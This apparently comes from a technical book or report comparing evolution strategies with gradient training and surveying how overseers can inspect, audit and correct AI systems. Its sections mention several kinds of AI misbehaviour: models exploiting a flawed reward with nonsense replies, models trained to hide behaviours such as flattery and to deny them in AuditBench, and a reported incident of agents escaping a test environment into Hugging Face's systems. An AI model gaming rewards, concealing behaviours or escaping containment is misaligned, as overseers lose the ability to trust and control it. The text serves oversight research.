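An engineer can choose a training method separately for each part of a program, and should choose one that uses the most detailed feedback available for that part. If a part has a useful gradient, backpropagation can usually train it with the least computation. The help-desk company can use backpropagation for its scoring network, direct trials for θ, and program search for extra branches. The company should then score the whole program on held-out messages, because changing one part can affect the best settings for another.

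Policy gradients and ES are often alternatives for training a language model on a reward. The noise in a policy gradient tends to grow with the number of actions in a run, because every action is random. ES adds randomness only once, to the parameters, so it is worth trying when runs are long and a good pretrained model is available. Policy gradients suit shorter runs in which attempts earn different rewards, because they use the network's derivatives and have better-established software.

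ES also suits networks with integer weights. A small update normally disappears when the software rounds it to the nearest permitted value. Cognizant AI Lab's *Quantized Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes a method that carries the rounding error forward so that small updates can add up to a whole unit. The method trains a compressed model in about the same memory as running it.

| System | Method to try first | Main limitation |
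|---|---|---|
| An ordinary network that is short of memory | Backpropagation with checkpointing | The recomputation makes each step slower |
| A network with a few hard steps and a differentiable path to the loss | Surrogate gradient | The surrogate loss can fall while the real one rises |
| A differentiable network that chooses words or tool calls | Policy gradient | It learns nothing if every attempt earns the same reward |
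| A few adjustable numbers in ordinary code | Direct trials of different values | The number of combinations grows quickly |
| A pretrained network with integer weights, or a reward that compares separate answers | ES | It needs far larger populations when starting from random weights |
| A program whose branches, loops or data structures are still unknown | Program search with a language model | It needs a fast evaluator that candidates can't exploit |
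| A small, fixed network of threshold or spiking units | ADMM | Every step needs its own solvable formula |
| An agent that combines a language model, tools and code | A mixture: policy gradient or ES for the model, program search for the code and prompts | Separately trained parts may work badly together |

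## What gradient-free training leaves in a network's weights

A transformer trained with evolution strategies (ES) is still differentiable, so an overseer who has the weights can run the usual gradient-based tools on it. The results may differ from those for a model trained with a gradient-based method such as GRPO, because the two methods can reach about the same accuracy through very different changes to the weights. The changes from ES are more likely to affect tasks outside the training.

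### Equal accuracy from different weights

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained the four-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B on four tasks with 200 examples each. ES used 30 copies per step, a noise scale of 0.0015 and a step size of 0.00075. GRPO ran without a penalty for moving away from the original model.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
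|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

They then trained the model on the four tasks one after another, with 100 ES steps for each, and measured how far the weights had moved from their original values, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. After the first task, the distance was 87.28 for ES and 1.00 for GRPO. Across the four checkpoints, ES had moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left about 88% of the weights within 0.00001 of their original values, while ES left only 2% to 4% within that range.

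The two methods also changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions. The cosine of the angle between the two changes, which would be 1 if they had the same direction and 0 if they were perpendicular, was around 0.0001. Two random directions in four billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.000016, so the overlap was tiny but larger than expected by chance.

Even so, the two solutions are compatible. Hoy and colleagues blended the weights of the ES and GRPO models in proportions of 25%, 50% and 75%, and the accuracy of the blends stayed close to or above a straight line between the accuracies of the two models. A blend that did much worse than both models would have shown a barrier between them.

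### A random walk through the weights

A short calculation explains the large distance. If the weights had no effect on the reward, each ES step would be purely random, with a typical length of α√(d/N), where α is the step size, d the number of weights and N the number of copies. Because the random steps point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up. After T steps, the expected squared distance is

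α²dT/N.

With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30, this is 7,500, and its square root is 86.6.

| ES steps in total | Predicted distance | Measured distance | GRPO at the same checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula predicts the distance to within 1% even though it assumes that no weight affects the reward. Nearly all the movement is therefore a random walk, as expected from the small share of useful movement in a single ES step. GRPO does not produce this random walk, because a weight with no effect on the reward gets a derivative of about zero and stays where it is.

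A single noisy copy at this noise scale is about 95 away from its parent, and 100 steps of training moved the model slightly less than that. At that distance, the random part of the movement does little harm to the trained task, but it can still harm other tasks, which the reward does not measure.

### How much the model forgets

Four groups, using different settings, disagree about how much evolution strategies make language models forget. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, from January 2026, reports severe forgetting. Hoy and colleagues found that forgetting depends on the number of steps. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, describe it as a drift that often reverses. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, from August, reports large movement in the weights without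 broad forgetting.

| Source | Models | ES training | Effect on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 200 Countdown puzzles, 500 steps, 30 copies | About a 10% drop from the best score on the one task tested |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, Llama 3B | Four tasks in a row, 200 examples each, 100 or 300 steps per task, 30 copies | Sharp drops with 300 steps, smaller ones with 100 |
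| Schweighofer and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B to 7B, Llama 3B | One task, 200 examples, 30 to 256 copies | With the 3B Qwen model on Countdown, an average drop of 5.2 points with 30 copies and 0.6 with 128 |
| *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* | Three models of 1.5B to 7B, and a 1.5B reasoning model | One or two passes through a mathematics data set, 32 copies | No broad decline |

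In the January experiment, the model nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 steps. Further training barely improved that score, while the model kept getting worse at HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The random-walk formula predicts this pattern because the weights keep moving after the useful learning has ended, so the simplest remedy is to stop training early.

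Limiting training to 100 steps per task did not fully prevent forgetting with ES. Hoy and colleagues' Qwen model fell from 74.5% on Countdown to 64.9% after learning the other three tasks with ES, on average over three runs, while with GRPO it went from 69.2% to 70.5%. The Llama model fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES but improved slightly with GRPO. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Qwen model fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. However, its instruction-following score rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO.

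Schweighofer and colleagues saw a model's HellaSwag score fall by 8 points in the first 300 steps and then recover fully, which suggests that the random walk had disturbed an ability without erasing it. But an overseer can't rely on this recovery, because over three runs with the same settings, the final HellaSwag score was still 8.2 points lower on average, with a standard deviation of 9.0. Models trained with GRPO also lost abilities in some settings, especially when training on logic puzzles reduced their accuracy on grade-school word problems.

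Both of their remedies limit the random walk. The first, using 128 copies instead of 30, should halve the distance according to the formula, and it roughly did. The second, anchored weight decay, pulls every weight slightly back towards its original value after each step. With 30 copies, it reduced the average drop on other tasks from 5.2 points to about 1, but it also reduced the gain on Countdown by 1.0 to 1.5 points. It added only 1% to 2% to the running time.

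The August experiments seem to contradict the earlier ones, since ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO. When the three models trained on word problems gave one answer per question, their scores on five tasks outside the training changed by an average of −0.5 to +1.5 points. The researchers blame the earlier forgetting on overfitting to only 200 examples.

Two other differences may matter as much, because a training run that changes a model less has less opportunity to damage it. Published figures imply that the three August models' weights typically changed by about 0.0008 each, while Hoy and colleagues' figures imply 0.0014 after the first task and 0.0027 after the fourth. The August models had changed a lot compared with GRPO, but not compared with the ES models that forgot. They had also learned less. On the word problems, ES changed accuracy by +2.9, +3.9 and −0.8 points,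 and GRPO by +7.8, +7.0 and +0.5.

Together, the results are consistent with a limit on how far the weights can drift before other abilities suffer. No one has established where that limit is for a given model, so a developer has to find it by testing.

### The range of answers

Models with similar first-try accuracy can also differ in range, which researchers measure with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time, it has an 81% chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts. If training lowers the 5% to 0.5%, that chance falls to 15%, even though first-try accuracy on the question has dropped by only 4.5 percentage points.

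*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* gives both measures for its four models. Each figure is an average over several tasks.

| Model | One answer: original / GRPO / ES | 32 answers: original / GRPO / ES |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3B | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
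| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |

GRPO did better in every case when the model was allowed one answer, and ES did better when it was allowed 32. *Beyond the Best Guess* reports the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters. On grade-school word problems, ES typically matched reinforcement learning at two answers and did better with more. With enough answers, the original Qwen2.5 models overtook the versions trained with reinforcement learning, but not those trained with ES.

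The usual explanation is that a policy gradient keeps raising the probability of answers that already succeed, which leaves less probability for rare ones. ES rewards a whole set of weights for its results and doesn't directly raise the probability of any particular answer. The wider range of answers helps in searching for a proof, but it may also mean that rare bad answers survive training. These experiments didn't test for that, because they measured only whether answers were right or wrong. An overseer needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in 1% of answers, so testing one answer per prompt would probably miss it.

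### Whether ES exploits a flawed reward less

Qiu and colleagues claim that ES is inherently less likely than reinforcement learning to exploit a flawed reward. Their evidence is the experiment in which they rewarded a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model for short answers. With no penalty, or a very weak one, for moving away from the original model, the model trained with GRPO sometimes learned to reply with a few nonsensical symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. The model trained with ES never gave such replies, even without a penalty, although its average reward was similar.

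ES also changed the model's behaviour less than GRPO did. KL divergence measures this change, and is zero if the trained model gives every word the same probability as the original did. One ES setting reached a reward of 0.919 with a divergence of 0.81, while the best GRPO setting reached 0.911 with a divergence of 1.59. These averages leave out the GRPO runs that exploited the reward, so they don't show how often that happened.

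Qiu and colleagues offer two reasons. GRPO samples words one at a time, so it can find by chance a single symbol that earns a high reward and then reinforce it. ES maximises the average reward of many noisy copies, so it should avoid an exploit that works only with very exact weights. Suppose an honest solution earns 0.8 in every copy, while an exploit earns 1.0 in only one copy in ten and nothing in the others. The averages are 0.8 and 0.1, so ES favours the honest solution.

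If the exploit survives in nine copies out of ten, its average is 0.9 and ES favors the exploit. The argument depends on exploits being fragile, and there is no general reason to expect that. For example, a help-desk program can avoid wrong replies by never replying, and that exploit is very robust to noise. Commenters on the LessWrong post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* raised this objection. They also pointed out that with little noise, ES estimates the same kind of slope as a policy gradient. One proposed testing fragility directly by adding noise to a model that has learned an exploit and measuring how quickly its reward falls.

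In the short-answer experiment, ES avoided an exploit that GRPO found under the same reward. The comparison with unpenalised GRPO is fair, since many developers now leave the penalty out. But the experiment had only two training questions and one kind of exploit, so it can't support a claim about rewards in general. Other kinds of evolutionary search have exploited their evaluators many times, as the falling poles and empty lists in Lehman and Clune's collection show.

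Qiu and colleagues go further in their impact statement, writing that models trained with ES are "less likely to lose ethical guardrails", but their experiment did not test any guardrails. Schweighofer and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, list the effect of ES on alignment and safety as a question for future work. The forgetting results give a reason to check, because a reward for solving an arithmetic puzzle does not protect a model's ability to refuse dangerous requests any more than it protects other unrelated abilities.

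### Comparing the weights before and after

An overseer can subtract the old weights from the new ones to see what training did. After GRPO, most of the differences are close to zero, and the rest point to the parts of the network that training used. After ES, nearly every weight has changed, and nearly all of the change is random.

Averaging ES runs with different seeds would cancel some of the randomness, but several runs would not be enough. If the useful part of the weight change is about as long as GRPO's whole change, roughly 1, and the random part has length 87, it would take about 7,600 runs to shrink the random part to the length of the useful part.

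Looking only at the largest changes is more practical but can mislead. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that most of the changes could be removed, by resetting small ones to zero, with little loss of accuracy on the trained task. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest 7.5% of the changes accounted for 41% of the squared distance. A random walk would give about 37%, so the size of a change is weak evidence of whether it came from the training objective or from random drift.

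The best clue may be an exception that Hoy and colleagues found to the random-walk formula. The large weight matrices followed it almost exactly, but the weights of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, did not. The August researchers also found many of the largest ES changes in those layers. Rounding could be part of the reason. The largest change in one of their models was 0.015625, exactly the gap between neighbouring numbers from 2 to 4 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format.

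These consequences are inferred from the geometry, not from trials of inspection tools on ES-trained models. A tool that examines how the finished network processes an input may work as well as before, since it doesn't compare the new weights with the old ones. But an overseer can't use a short list of changed weights to decide which behaviours to test. Hoy and colleagues measured how much each round of training on one task shifted the model's word probabilities on the other three, relative to the shift on the trained task. The average ratio was 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, though it varied widely between ES runs. Tests should therefore cover abilities that seem unrelated to the training, including refusals, and be repeated for each new run.

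### Replaying a run from seeds and scores

ES partly offsets this with a very compact training record. The update at each step depends only on the seeds, the copies' rewards and a few fixed settings. Anyone who has these and the original weights can regenerate the noise, repeat the updates and recover the model as it was after any step, without running it on any tasks. To replay a GRPO run, they would have to store every update or repeat the training.

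A run with 500 steps and 30 copies produces 15,000 seeds and 15,000 rewards. At four bytes each, they take up 120 kilobytes, while one saved version of a seven-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes. In 2023, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues estimated that a related search method, which needs only one number per step, could record 20,000 steps with a 66-billion-parameter model in less than 0.1 megabytes.

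An auditor could use the record to check the developer's account of the training by rebuilding a random sample of copies, running them on the same tasks and comparing their rewards with the recorded ones. If 5% of the recorded rewards were false, checking 60 copies would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one false reward. A rebuilt copy should earn the same reward because it always picks the most likely word, although small differences between processors can occasionally change a word and therefore a reward. The developer also has to keep the tasks and the scoring code, since the rewards can't be interpreted or checked without them.

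An exact replay also has to reproduce the original run's rounding errors. Qiu and colleagues' software adds noise to the weights and later subtracts it, which in 16-bit arithmetic doesn't always restore the original weights. The replay must repeat those additions and subtractions in the same order, with the same random-number generator and number format, or its weights will gradually diverge from the original run's.

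## Inspecting a system that has no end-to-end gradient

People who inspect a neural network use its gradient to find which inputs or parts caused an output, which inputs would produce the worst behaviour, and which training examples shaped a behaviour. In a learned program that combines networks with branches, sampled words and outside tools, they can use gradients inside each network but not across the whole program. To inspect the whole program, they have to change something, run the program again and compare the results, which usually takes far more computation. However, they can read the source code and logs for the steps between the networks.

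### Which words and parts caused an output

The simplest gradient method, saliency, uses the derivative of an output with respect to each input. The help-desk program's network turns each word of a message into a list of numbers, and one backward pass gives the derivative of the urgency score s with respect to all of them. These derivatives roughly rank the words by their effect on s. But the hard threshold θ makes the derivative of the final reply zero for every word. An inspector can instead delete one word at a time and rerun the program to find which words decided the reply. That takes 200 runs for a 200-word message, and it misses cases where either of two words would have been enough to produce the same reply.

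Activation patching does the same for the internal parts of a network. It takes the value that a part computes for one prompt, replaces it with the value from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much the output changes. Each part needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If a part has the value a for the first prompt and a′ for the second, and M is the output of interest, then

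effect on M ≈ (a′ − a) · dM/da.

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole network, however many parts the network has (*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, 2023).

The table shows what it takes to rank 10,000 parts. The last column is for a coding agent that works for 20 minutes per run and whose parts might be lines of code, prompts, tools and pieces of the language model.

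| Method | Runs or passes | At 0.1 seconds each | At 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off every part in turn | 10,000 | 17 minutes | 139 days |
| Attribution patching | 3 | 0.3 seconds | impossible without a gradient |
| Attribution patching, then exact tests of the top 100 | 103 | 10 seconds | impossible without a gradient |
| Switch off half the parts, then half of the suspect half, and so on | 14 | 1.4 seconds | 5 hours |

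Repeated halving is quick, but it works only if a single part is responsible. It also works better on rules and tools than on networks, because switching off half of a network usually ruins its output.

The 139 days are an underestimate. An agent samples its words, so one run per part is not enough. Suppose the agent fixes a bug in 40% of its runs, and in 30% when a certain part is removed. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 350 runs with the part and 350 without it. At 20 minutes each, the 350 runs without it take almost five days of machine time for a single part. An inspector can save much of this time by replaying a recorded session with the same tool responses up to the step in question, then changing only that step.

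### When the gradient estimate is wrong

Attribution patching assumes that the output keeps changing at the rate measured at the starting value. Suppose a part's value, a, goes from 2 to 5, and the next step outputs a − 3 if a is above 3 and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 2, but the estimated effect is zero because the slope at a = 2 is zero.

*SAGE* (2024) describes a remedy called integrated gradients, which averages the slopes at several points between the two values. Here the slopes at 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 are 0, 1 and 1. Their average is two thirds, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives 2, the right answer. If the next step were a hard threshold at 3, all the slopes would be zero, so averaging them would not help and the inspector would have to make the change and see what happens.

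Attribution patching's errors can be large even in ordinary language models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared its estimates with exact patching in models of up to nine billion parameters. For the five parts with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and the task. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated one part's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th, so an inspector who checked only the top 20 would have missed it.

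Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, so it can't be predicted from the part alone. Zhang and Wang measure this response with a second backward pass, which moved the GPT-2 part up to 12th place. The same calculation gives a score that warns when an estimate may be wrong. In one model, it flagged 40% of the parts and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though most of the flagged estimates were fine.

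*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) tests a small sample of a model's parts exactly and uses the median error in their gradient estimates to correct the estimates for the rest. This works because many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. In a model with nine billion parameters, the correction reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time checking the largest estimates. A sensible routine is therefore to use the gradient to choose a shortlist, test the shortlist exactly, and also test a random sample of the rest to see what the shortlist missed.

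### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the intermediate steps between a prompt and one word of a model's output. Researchers build it in four stages:

1. They train transcoders, which are networks that imitate some of the model's layers using features that people can more easily interpret.
2. They run the model on a prompt, freeze its attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values from that run, and add an error term for whatever the transcoders miss.
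3. The frozen model is linear, so they can use derivatives to calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one.
4. They remove the weak links and interpret what is left.

A graph can be very large, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits it to the 7,500 most influential features, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. The frozen model matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt only because the error terms add back whatever the transcoders miss, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). When transcoders replace the layers completely, the most likely next word matches the original model's on only about 50% of prompts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

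In an agent, the third stage works only within a single call to the language model. If the word is part of a search query, the inspector cannot take a derivative through the search engine. The inspector can instead use the agent's log to find the text the search returned, see where it entered the next call, and build a new graph there. To check the link between the two graphs, the inspector can edit the returned text and rerun the next call. Graphing every word of a long session would take far too much work, so the inspector also has to use the log to choose which words to graph.

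### Finding the worst inputs

A gradient-based attack starts from an ordinary input and uses the derivative of a harmful output's probability to decide what to change. In an image, the attacker can shift every pixel slightly. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so in a text the attacker can only use the gradient to pick promising word swaps, and then has to test them.

A missing or misleading gradient can make a system look more robust than it is. Suppose the help-desk company adds a filter that blocks any message whose suspicion score passes a hard limit. A gradient-based attack stalls because the derivative through the filter is zero, but a slightly different wording might still get through.

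An attacker without a gradient can try many inputs and build on those that come closest to causing harm, or develop an attack on a similar network that has a gradient and then try it on the real system. Both methods are slow when failures are rare. If one input in a million causes a failure, a tester needs about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of finding one. If the failure needs a trigger of three particular words in order, from a vocabulary of 50,000, the trigger is one of 125 trillion possibilities. A gradient may not help much here either, since the network's output can be nearly flat until all three words are present. But if a branch in ordinary code checks for the phrase, anyone who reads the code can find it.

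Language models can now write the test inputs. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny them when asked. An investigator agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The rate rose to 58.0% when a second language model wrote many varied text openings for the investigated model to continue.

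Tools that read or altered the target's activations, the values computed inside the network, helped less. On one group of models they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they did not help on the most thoroughly trained ones. The experiment shows that an inspector can find many hidden behaviours without gradients. It doesn't show that good prompts are better than gradients, because none of the tools was a gradient-based attack. The behaviours were also artificial, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from such tests may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

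Reading a network's activations requires access to the network but no derivatives, so it also works on a network inside a non-differentiable program. One recent tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that this tool matched or beat the best methods that only query the model being inspected on two of three tests of uncovering hidden information.

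### Which training examples shaped a behaviour

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if its developer retrained it without a particular example. The estimated change in the parameters is

H⁻¹g/n,

where g is the gradient of the loss on that example, n is the number of training examples, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying this change by the gradient of an output gives the estimated change in that output.

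Suppose a program predicts waiting times with a single number w, trained on four past waits of 1, 2, 3 and 10 minutes. With the loss ½(w − x)² for a wait of x minutes, the best w is the average, 4. For the 10-minute wait, the gradient g is 4 − 10 = −6 and the second derivative H is 1, so removing that example should change w by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. Retraining on the other three waits gives 2. The estimated change has the right sign but is too small, because the method assumes that removing one example makes little difference.

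The estimates can be much less accurate in language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that an example may score highly because it shares some other feature with the test case. For instance, a message about a password might seem to have taught the help-desk network about urgency when it merely has the same greeting as the test message.

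Retraining without a training example directly measures that example's influence and needs no gradient of the finished system. Testing 10,000 examples one at a time takes 10,000 training runs, so in practice researchers remove examples in groups. Even then, retraining takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 hours of processor time to check its influence estimates by retraining.

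Code produced by program search is often easier to trace, if the developer kept the earlier versions. An inspector who wonders about the help-desk program's "locked out" branch can find the version that introduced it, then run that version and its parent on the ten test messages. The results show that the branch changed only one reply, so the search kept it because of a single message.

For a network trained with evolution strategies, an inspector might be able to use the record of seeds and rewards to estimate how a single training question affected the network. If the developer logged each perturbed copy's reward on every question, the inspector could recalculate the updates with one question left out. The result would be approximate, because leaving out the question would also have changed the later copies and their rewards.

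### What source code and logs add

Suppose the help-desk program can also pay refunds, and ordinary code refuses any refund above $100. An inspector can check this limit in several ways:

- **Unit test:** request a refund of $150 and see whether the code refuses it. This takes a fraction of a second but covers one case.
- **Execution trace:** record every branch, value and tool call in a real session, and look at what happened to each request. This covers only the sessions that took place.
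- **Static analysis:** have software examine the code without running it and list every route to the payment function, including routes that no customer has used yet. Such tools miss some faults and raise false alarms about others, because no tool can answer every question about every program.
- **Formal proof:** show mathematically that no input leads to a refund above $100, whatever the network requests.

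The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the network, because the limit lies outside it. No number of tests could provide the same guarantee. But the proof covers only the property the engineer wrote down, which ten refunds of $100 to the same customer would not violate. Static analysis and proof are also less useful for an agent that writes and runs new code as it works, since that code doesn't exist yet when the inspector examines the program.

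The parts of an agent often communicate in text, such as plans, search queries and error messages. An inspector can read this text and test whether it matters by editing it and rerunning the later steps. If the inspector replaces the agent's plan with a different one and the agent still does the same thing, the plan did not cause the action.

The amount of text makes inspection difficult. In the setup that Zhang's survey cites, the average software task is 131,000 tokens long, which is roughly 100,000 words, or more than six hours of reading. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators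 acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

### Inspecting one wrong reply

With θ at 0.60 and no extra branches, the help-desk program gave the message "My password fails and I'm locked out" a score of 0.41 and sent a routine reply. An inspector could find the cause as follows. The new numbers are invented for illustration.

1. **Trace the run.** The log shows a score of 0.41, a comparison with 0.60 that came out false, and a lookup in the routine table under "password". The lookup worked properly, so the fault is in the score or the threshold.
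2. **Check the threshold.** Lowering θ to 0.41 would correct this reply but make two others wrong, so the score is the more likely fault.
3. **Use the gradient inside the network.** The derivatives of the score suggest that "password" lowers it most. Replacing the word with a neutral one should raise the score by an estimated 0.12, to 0.53, which would not change the reply.
4. **Test the change exactly.** With the word replaced, the network gives 0.63 and the program sends an urgent reply. The gradient found the right word but underestimated its effect.
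5. **Look for the cause in the training data.** Influence functions point to dozens of routine messages from people who wanted to change their passwords. The inspector retrains the small network with fewer of them, and the score rises.
6. **Read the rest.** With two tables and 40 topics, there are only 80 possible replies, so the inspector can read them all.

The second step requires only the list of scores, and the sixth requires no runs. The inspector uses gradients only in the third and fifth steps, and confirms both results by experiment.

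### Whether programs are easier to read than networks

People can clearly inspect small programs by reading them. Anyone can understand the "locked out" branch this way, which isn't possible with a million weights. People can also read the short formula that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres line by line.

Long programs are harder to inspect. The component of Claude Code that Marcus described has 486 branch points. If each offered two independent choices, there would be about 10¹⁴⁶ paths through the code. A person could understand every line and still not know what the lines do together. Evolved code can also keep useless lines and confusing names as long as they don't lower the score, since selection usually depends only on that.

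Recent studies do not suggest that code written by language models is unusually hard to read. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compared it with human code in 2,735 programming scenarios and found it about as readable overall, though with different kinds of problems. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs in the generated code, but its solutions to hard problems had structural faults that the human solutions did not. In *code_transformed* (2025), the models' Python had more complicated branching than human code, while nearly all the models wrote simpler C and C++. A review, *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025), concludes that generated code can be readable, but that developers can't assume it will be easy to maintain.

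Most of this evidence comes from automatic measurements of solutions to separate problems. It does little to show whether a person could find a hidden fault in thousands of lines of code that a search has edited over many generations.

Boosted trees are an older example of the same difficulty. Each tree is a small set of if-else rules, but the model's prediction is a sum over many trees. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra examine 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. Astra could only submit patient data and see the predictions, and it then wrote a simpler formula for each model. The formulas explained 97.7% of the variation in the boosted trees' predictions and 94.1% in the neural networks', so Astra could approximate the trees closely without a gradient. Giving it the weights of two of the networks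 made almost no difference.

Liu and Yang had also planted a flaw in 24 of the models, and Astra found it in 69 of 72 runs. But of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed. Most of these were real but small irregularities, while 15% of all the checked reports described something that was not in the model. A script written for the three types of flaw found all 24 flaws. The models had only 25 inputs, which makes them much easier to audit than an agent.

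The best-known warning about evolved designs comes from hardware. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm to configure 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock. Each cell responds in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of either tone lasts at least 20,000 times as long, and many people had thought the task impossible. After about 4,100 generations, the circuit worked perfectly.

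Adrian Thompson then fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of them had no wired path to the output, so they would have looked useless on a wiring diagram. Fixing one of these cells, whose output connected to nothing, severely damaged the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also malfunctioned when the chip was much warmer or colder than during evolution, and its score fell by about 7% when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

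Thompson had the complete design, all 1,800 bits of it, but that was not enough to explain the behaviour. Experiments revealed more, but his automatic test missed several cells whose individual effects were too small to detect. Holding all of these cells fixed at once caused a noticeable fault. An inspector who switches off the parts of a network one at a time can likewise miss parts whose effects are noticeable only in combination.

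Ordinary software isn't exposed to electrical effects like these, but evolved code can still depend on things its source does not show, such as a flaw in a simulator or the way one version of a language model responds to a prompt. Running the program on different machines and with different model versions can reveal such dependence. When the source consists largely of calls to a language model, understanding the program still requires understanding the network.

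### When an auditor is refused a gradient that exists

When a developer merely withholds the gradients, an outside auditor can use much the same substitutes, but can also press for more access.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. The results depend heavily on which queries the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the tests can fix the answers without fixing the underlying fault. With queries alone, the auditor also can't study components separately, for example to see whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. They describe letting auditors run any analysis on the developer's machines, including gradient calculations, without being able to copy the weights. They also want auditors to have documents, source code and training data, which they call outside-the-box access.

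*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of queries, which show how the system behaves, whatever is inside it, and pose less risk to the developer's secrets. The paper treats query access as the necessary minimum and considers when an audit needs more, which seems to depend on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to act as auditors and varied their resources. For measuring unfair treatment of two groups, more queries and computation mattered more than deeper access. Deeper access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. The auditors had access to activations at most, so the experiments don't show how much gradients would have added.

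In practice, access varies widely. When the non-profit METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could query the model and read its raw reasoning (METR, 2026). In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations deeper access, which can include model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI can withhold information from at least one of them on grounds such as security, Mother Jones reports. Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, though Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still set the terms.

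Regulators in the European Union no longer have to rely on such promises. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request a general-purpose model's weights and source code, and any access that the provider's own employees have. With the weights, the Commission's experts could compute the gradients. Hard branches and search engine responses have no derivative to compute, so for those parts an auditor should ask for the source code, complete logs and the ability to rerun the system with changes.

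## Correcting a system that has no end-to-end gradient

Once an inspector has found a fault, the developer has to remove it without breaking anything else. Developers usually do this in a differentiable network by fine-tuning. They collect examples of the unwanted behaviour, write down what the network should have done, and train it on the corrections. Training adjusts every parameter that contributed to the error, so the developer doesn't need to know where the fault lies.

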